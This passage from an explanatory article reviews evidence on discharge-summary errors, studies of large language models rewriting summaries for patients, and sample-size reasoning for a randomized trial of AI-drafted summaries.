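In *Medical Errors Related to Discontinuity of Care*, Moore, Wisnivesky and colleagues (2003) compared the hospital records of 86 patients with the notes from their first primary care visit after discharge. The New York hospital they studied didn't normally send summaries to its affiliated primary care practice. For 42 percent of the patients, the primary care doctor's list left out at least one medicine that the hospital had prescribed. Of the 45 patients for whom the hospital had planned further tests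 or procedures, ten had at least one that the primary care doctor neither followed up nor rejected.

One patient's case resembled that of the invented woman with the lung nodule. The patient, who was 60, had gone to hospital with asthma, and a chest X-ray there showed an abnormal pattern in her lungs. The hospital planned a CT scan and an appointment with a lung specialist, but neither happened, and the primary care doctor's notes didn't mention the plan. She returned to hospital about a month later with worsening breathlessness. A scan suggested sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, but couldn't rule out cancer.

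The odds of readmission were about six times as high for patients with a missed test or procedure, but the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 30.3. Moore and colleagues reviewed the six patients who had both a missed test and a readmission, and thought the missed test might have contributed to the readmission in three of them. The study had no comparison group whose doctors received summaries, so it measured how often follow-up plans were missed but not how often a summary would have prevented this.

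The Swedish study *Medication report reduces number of medication errors when elderly patients are discharged* compared 248 patients whose hospital sent a report on their medicines with 179 patients who had no report. At least one medication error affected 32 percent of patients with the report and 66 percent of those without it. Errors with a moderate or high risk of clinical consequences affected 15 and 32 percent, respectively. This is better evidence than a link between late summaries and readmission, because the researchers introduced the report and then measured something it could directly affect.

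The result suggests that AI drafts could help patients most by listing medications accurately, though an inaccurate list could easily do harm. A draft that explained every medication change could prevent errors, but one that repeated the invented patient's old ramipril dose would pass an error on to her GP.

### Versions for patients

Several teams have asked a model to rewrite a finished discharge summary in plain language. Success at this is weak evidence of how well a model can draft a summary from the record. When rewriting, the model starts with a few pages in which a doctor has already chosen the important facts, so it mainly has to explain them without losing or changing any. To draft a summary, it would also have to find those facts, such as a lung nodule mentioned among thousands of sentences.

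*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test at New York University in which a model rewrote 50 summaries, cutting their average length from 1,520 to 338 words. The new versions scored significantly higher for understandability, but reviewers rated them entirely complete in only 56 of 100 reviews, and 18 reviews raised safety concerns about omissions and inaccuracies. Cutting so much text risks leaving out something the patient needs.

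A later study, *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o to simplify 20 cardiology summaries. Medical experts agreed that the result was complete in 78 percent of ratings when the model rewrote the whole text at once, and in 92 percent when it worked section by section. They agreed that the text was correct in 85 percent of ratings with the first method and 80 percent with the second. The model also added lifestyle advice, which experts considered harmless in 88 percent of ratings. A doctor therefore has to check new recommendations as well as the wording.

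In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 553 patients at Duke University's health system understood original and rewritten summaries. According to slides from a 2025 talk (DCRI, 2025), they picked one summary for each of four conditions: pneumonia, heart failure, stroke and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. GPT-4 then rewrote each one for a patient with low health literacy. Each participant read two originals and two rewritten versions, assigned at random, and answered questions after each.

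The rewritten versions raised scores on the multiple-choice questions by 1.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.26), according to a January 2026 report by the medical news service 2 Minute Medicine. There were four questions, so readers got about one more right if each was worth one point. Participants also felt they understood more and felt more confident. Comprehension improved more for Black and Hispanic participants and for people who reported less health knowledge.

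These are good results, and random assignment makes confounding an unlikely explanation, but they may overstate what a hospital would see. The researchers tested only four translations, using the prompts that had produced the most readable and comprehensive ones. A hospital would have to send out thousands, including the bad ones. The participants were also reading about someone else's illness, while patients reading their own summaries may be tired and dealing with a new diagnosis and several medicines.

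Another limitation is that only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished. Those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and less educated, so the study lost many of the people whom plain language seems to help most. If they left because the questionnaire was too hard, the results don't show how well they would have understood either version.

*AI Patient Letters Improve Discharge Understanding* describes a more recent experiment that also used other people's cases. Participants read a short case description, then both the standard letter and GPT-4's patient-friendly version, in either order. Having each person read both versions keeps differences in education and reading ability from skewing the comparison, but the second letter has an advantage because the reader already knows the case.

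Patients need to understand their letter, but they also need to take the right dose and attend the right appointments, which a comprehension test can't measure. A clear letter can make a mistake more harmful. If a model rewrote the invented summary perfectly, the woman would clearly understand its mistaken instruction to take 5 mg of ramipril. But she might notice that the box from the hospital says 2.5 mg and ask about it, which is one good reason to give patients a letter they can read.

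### A trial of AI drafts

Stanford's pilot couldn't have shown an effect on readmission because it had no control group and covered only 384 discharges. A randomized trial could do so by having some doctors edit AI drafts while others write summaries as usual. Horwitz told CardioExchange that a randomized trial of summary quality would be unethical. That is a strong objection to deliberately giving patients poor summaries, but in this trial a doctor would write or check every summary.

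Suppose 15 percent of patients normally return within 30 days and the researchers want to detect a fall to 13 percent. The number of patients needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two readmission rates, 0.15 and 0.13. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5 percent significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This gives

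n = 7.85 × 0.2406 / 0.0004 ≈ 4,720

or about 9,440 patients in total. For a 90 percent chance, the trial would need about 6,320 in each group. Stanford's 24-bed unit discharged about 38 patients a week, so it would take nearly five years to reach even the smaller total. Twenty-five units of that size could do it in ten weeks.

That assumes the trial randomizes individual patients, so the same doctor might use a draft for one and not the next. Doctors could then carry habits from the drafts into the summaries they write alone. Randomizing whole medical teams would reduce this problem, but patients of the same team tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less information. The researchers would have to multiply the sample size by

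1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per team and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 200 patients per team and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99, and the trial would need about 28,000 patients from 142 teams.

Expecting a fall of two percentage points may also be too optimistic. The entire difference between prompt and late summaries at Johns Hopkins was 1.1 points, and detecting a difference that small would take about 16,000 patients per group, even without the multiplier.

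Medication errors would be a much more practical main outcome. If 42 percent of patients had an error, as in New York, and the drafts reduced this to 32 percent, about 360 patients per group would be enough, before allowing for the grouping of patients by team. Researchers could count missed tests in the same patients and track readmissions as a secondary outcome.

As in an error audit, the people counting errors would need the full hospital record. If a summary left out a lung nodule and the GP therefore never ordered a scan, the GP would still have followed the summary perfectly.
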